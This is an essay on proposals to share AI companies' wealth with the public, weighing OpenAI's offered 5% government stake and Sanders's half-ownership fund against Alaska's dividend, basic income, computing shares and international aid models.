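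A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The stake would be worth $62.5 billion at OpenAI's latest target of $1.25 trillion, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), though no one has yet paid that price. Divided equally, the stake would give each American $125 to $183 in shares. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would send each person $5 to $7 a year.

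A 5% public stake in AI companies, the size the industry has in mind, would not make Americans rich. President Trump likes the idea of a public stake and said in June that it would, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's office values a 50% stake in the largest American AI businesses at $7 trillion, so a 5% stake would be worth $700 billion. Each American would own about $2,050 in shares and receive $82 a year.

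Nobody has settled who would hold the shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that they could go into "Trump accounts", investment accounts that the US government created for children. That would spread ownership but leave out the adults most likely to lose their jobs soon. If the government kept the shares, Americans would have a say over them only through elections, and a 5% stake is rarely enough to win a shareholder vote on its own.

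In July, Axios described the talks as very preliminary, and Congress would probably have to approve a deal. In October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that the companies were still only beginning to sketch their plans.

Alaska's experience gives some idea of how secure such payments would be. The state has saved part of its oil income since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Its constitution protects the savings but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, cutting each resident's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled the next year that lawmakers had to approve the dividend each year, so residents had no automatic right to it.

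Alaska's fund now holds over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident. It releases about 5% a year, or about $6,000 each, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000. Most of the rest helps pay for state services. Residents benefit from those too, but a large public fund doesn't necessarily pay people much directly.

### Half of the largest AI companies

Sanders has proposed a far larger transfer. His bill, introduced in June 2026, would make the largest AI companies give half their shares to a public fund. He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI companies built their systems from humanity's collective knowledge and should share the wealth.

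According to its official summary, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. They would pay in shares within 90 days. Companies that also do other business would have to separate it from their AI business, so that the public would own half of the AI business only. Smaller companies would pay the same tax once they reached the threshold.

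The fund would pay out 5% of its market value each year. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each American. At a more cautious 4%, it would be about $820. Direct payments could be smaller, because the bill also lets the government spend the money on health care, education and housing. If direct payments took the same share as in Alaska, each American would get about $170 a year.

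The $7 trillion estimate depends on including many companies besides chatbot makers. If Anthropic is valued at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, half of each would provide about $1.4 trillion in total, a fifth of the estimate. The rest would have to come from other developers and from businesses such as chip makers and data centre owners. Including those businesses could make the fund more durable if, as Growiec and colleagues expect, computers and robots keep generating income after the income from AI software dwindles.

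If share prices halved, the payment would also halve, to about $510. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, responds that the companies would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a family that relied on the payment would still lose half of it.

Supporters could also reply that the payments would tend to rise when people needed them most, since AI that replaced many workers would probably make AI companies more valuable. That is an advantage over a fixed payment, but it would disappear if workers lost their jobs while competition kept AI companies' prices and profits low.

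### Would the public get half the votes?

A seven-person commission would run Sanders's fund. The president would nominate its members from a list that Congress provided, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and one seat would go to an expert in AI safety. The commission would use its votes to block company decisions that harmed Americans.

This would give the public a kind of say that no other plan offers. A voter who thought a company was moving too fast could support a president who would nominate more cautious commissioners. But this influence would be indirect, and the commissioners' independence would depend on whether a president could dismiss them for their votes. A small group of commissioners would also have great influence over every large AI company, which could help an ambitious official seize power, a risk that 80,000 Hours warns about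 with government oversight in general.

Owning half of a company might also bring much less than half of its votes. The bill takes its 50% in proportion to each company's existing shares, but Anthropic's founders hold their voting majority in a single share that brings no income. If the fund received half of the Class A shares and no part of the founders' share, it would have about 25% of the general vote and could not elect any director by itself. The Treasury would have to solve this problem when it writes the detailed rules for the commission to have the power that Sanders promises.

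The fund would also lose votes over time if it raised money by selling shares. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, the public's stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 24% after 14 years, however much the share price rose. To keep its votes, the fund would need the companies to pay dividends, or it would have to send people less money.

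Policy analysts quoted by The Center Square, a news service, said the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and push AI work overseas. The bill would still tax companies that moved abroad if they kept their management in the US or kept mostly the same shareholders. That might stop Anthropic from leaving, but it wouldn't stop a founder from starting a new company in London.

The threshold would also cause problems. A company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $200 million would owe a half stake in itself. Some companies would probably split up or stop growing to stay below the threshold, and investors would pay less for any start-up likely to cross it. AI companies could also move to another country, unlike the oil fields in Norway, where companies still drill despite a 78% tax on profits. A lower rate that rose gradually would bring in less money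 from today's companies but do less to discourage new ones.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. If it did pass, a later Congress could reduce the payments or sell the shares.

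### Would a public stake protect companies from regulation?

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to let the company release its products, but it may also have to decide whether a new model is too dangerous. Axios made this point about OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), an analysis for investors, adds that a public stake would make OpenAI harder to attack politically and harder to tax heavily. On this view, OpenAI would be giving up the stake in exchange for that protection before it sells shares to the public.

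The financial part of this criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the US government already gains when AI companies do well. It taxes company profits at 21%, before deductions and credits. Owning 5% of the shares would add to that existing financial interest. A personal blog post, *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, opposes the offer but gives two examples in which revenue didn't stop governments from regulating: Britain promoted electric cars despite its revenue from fossil fuels, and governments tax cigarettes but still control them strictly.

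The political part is more persuasive. Few voters know how much tax an AI company pays, but many would notice a falling balance in an account with their name on it. According to the same blog post, the US administration began supporting the chip maker Intel after taking a 10% stake in it.

Sanders's bill would give people the most money and influence, but also the strongest reason to oppose safety rules, because they would lose more if AI share prices fell. If a safety rule lowered those prices by 10%, each American would lose less than a dollar a year under OpenAI's offer, which nobody would protest about. The loss under Sanders's bill would be about $100 a year, enough for some politicians to campaign against the rule.

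To balance this, Sanders's bill would require the commission to promote public safety and workers' welfare along with the fund's financial health. These aims will sometimes conflict, and the commissioners would then have to choose. A fund could reduce the conflict by owning shares in companies throughout the economy, as Norway's does abroad. It would then lose less if regulators stopped one AI company, but it would have fewer votes in each company. Alternatively, a separate regulator with no responsibility for the fund's value could make the safety decisions.

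### Cash or computing power

A basic income wouldn't require the government to own anything. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, compared with total federal revenue of around $5.2 trillion in 2025. A government fund that paid out 4% a year would need about $103 trillion in assets to cover this, nearly 15 times the value of Sanders's fund. Basic income at this level is therefore plausible only if AI makes the country much richer, or if the payments replace a large part of current government spending.

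In a study that Altman helped finance, researchers tested payments of this size on a small scale. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the larger payment led people to work about 1.3 hours less a week. In a companion study, the same team found that stress fell only temporarily and physical health did not improve.

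Three years may be too short for money to affect people's physical health, and the recipients knew the payments would stop. The study is also weak evidence about a world in which most people have no jobs to return to. But it suggests that cash alone may not bring the medical gains that make AI attractive. Someone with an extra $1,000 a month might still be unable to afford a treatment for ageing, or to find a clinic that offered it.

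In 2024, Altman suggested a different way to share the gains, which he called "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model and could use it, sell it or give it away. Someone might run her own AI assistant on it or rent it to a hospital.

A share of computing capacity could hold its value if computers earned most of the income in an automated economy. It might also give people some practical power, since they could use AI for purposes that a government or company had ignored. But they wouldn't necessarily control the machines. If OpenAI ran the data centre, it could forbid some uses or shut off an account, as AI companies do now. People would be more secure if they owned the hardware through a cooperative or public fund and could elect the managers who set the rules for using it.

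### What Americans say about payments

Older polls on basic income found Americans closely divided. Gallup and Northeastern University surveyed 3,297 adults in autumn 2017 and found that 48% supported a universal basic income to help Americans who lose their jobs to advances in AI, while 52% opposed it.

In summer 2020 the Pew Research Center asked 11,001 adults about the federal government paying all adult citizens around $1,000 a month, whether or not they work. It found 45% in favour and 54% against. About two thirds of people under 30 supported the idea.

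Neither question mentioned a public stake in AI companies. People who dislike paying higher taxes to fund an income for others might be happier with a dividend from something they own, as Alaskans have, but some people who support payments might not want the government to own companies. Both surveys were done before most people had used a chatbot, so opinion may have changed a good deal since.

### People outside the countries that build AI

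Sanders's argument applies to far more people than his bill does. If humanity's knowledge made AI possible, a teacher in Kenya has the same sort of claim as a teacher in Vermont. Dividing the fund's yearly $350 billion among everyone on Earth would give each person about $42. An American would hardly miss that amount, but low-income countries could use it to nearly double their health spending, which was about $45 per person in 2021, according to the WHO.

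American voters have little reason to choose this, because nearly all of the money would go abroad. Amodei described the central problem as "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*. But any national fund, however generous, leaves out most of the world's people. The windfall clause and Anthropic's fund could reach people in any country, since no electorate has to approve each payment, but neither guarantees that it will.

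*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing money, AI systems, and the resources for building them, such as computing power. Free access to an AI system may be the easiest to arrange. In the Kenyan trial, AI advice cost very little, but most patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure still went untreated. Access to AI would therefore help much more if it came with money for clinics and drugs.

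Sharing computing power would give poorer countries more independence. They could adapt AI to their own languages and diseases, and would lose less if a foreign company withdrew its service. But sharing could also help dangerous uses of AI spread. A possible compromise is to offer access in return for accepting safety rules, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. This would give poorer countries a real say only if they helped write the rules.

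The UN's current proposal is much more modest. In February 2026 Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI skills, data and computing power. That is a one-time sum of less than 50 cents for each person in those countries. The fund could train specialists and pay for some shared computers, but it wouldn't replace anyone's income.

Past promises between countries also give reason for caution. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. In 2024 they gave 0.33% on average, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached the target. A government that misses it faces no penalty, and the people who go without the aid can't vote in its elections. A tax or contract that a court could enforce would be more reliable, but countries would have to agree to it before they knew which of them would gain the most from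 AI.

The Global Fund, which helped to pay for HIV drugs, shows that donors can share decisions as well as money. Its board has 20 votes, divided equally between donors and the countries and groups that receive its help, with one vote for communities affected by the diseases it fights. If the board can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes on each side. Donors still have power over patients because they can stop giving, but they can't decide alone how to spend the money they have given. A fund that held AI shares permanently could adopt the same voting rule and would not have to ask donors for more money every few years.
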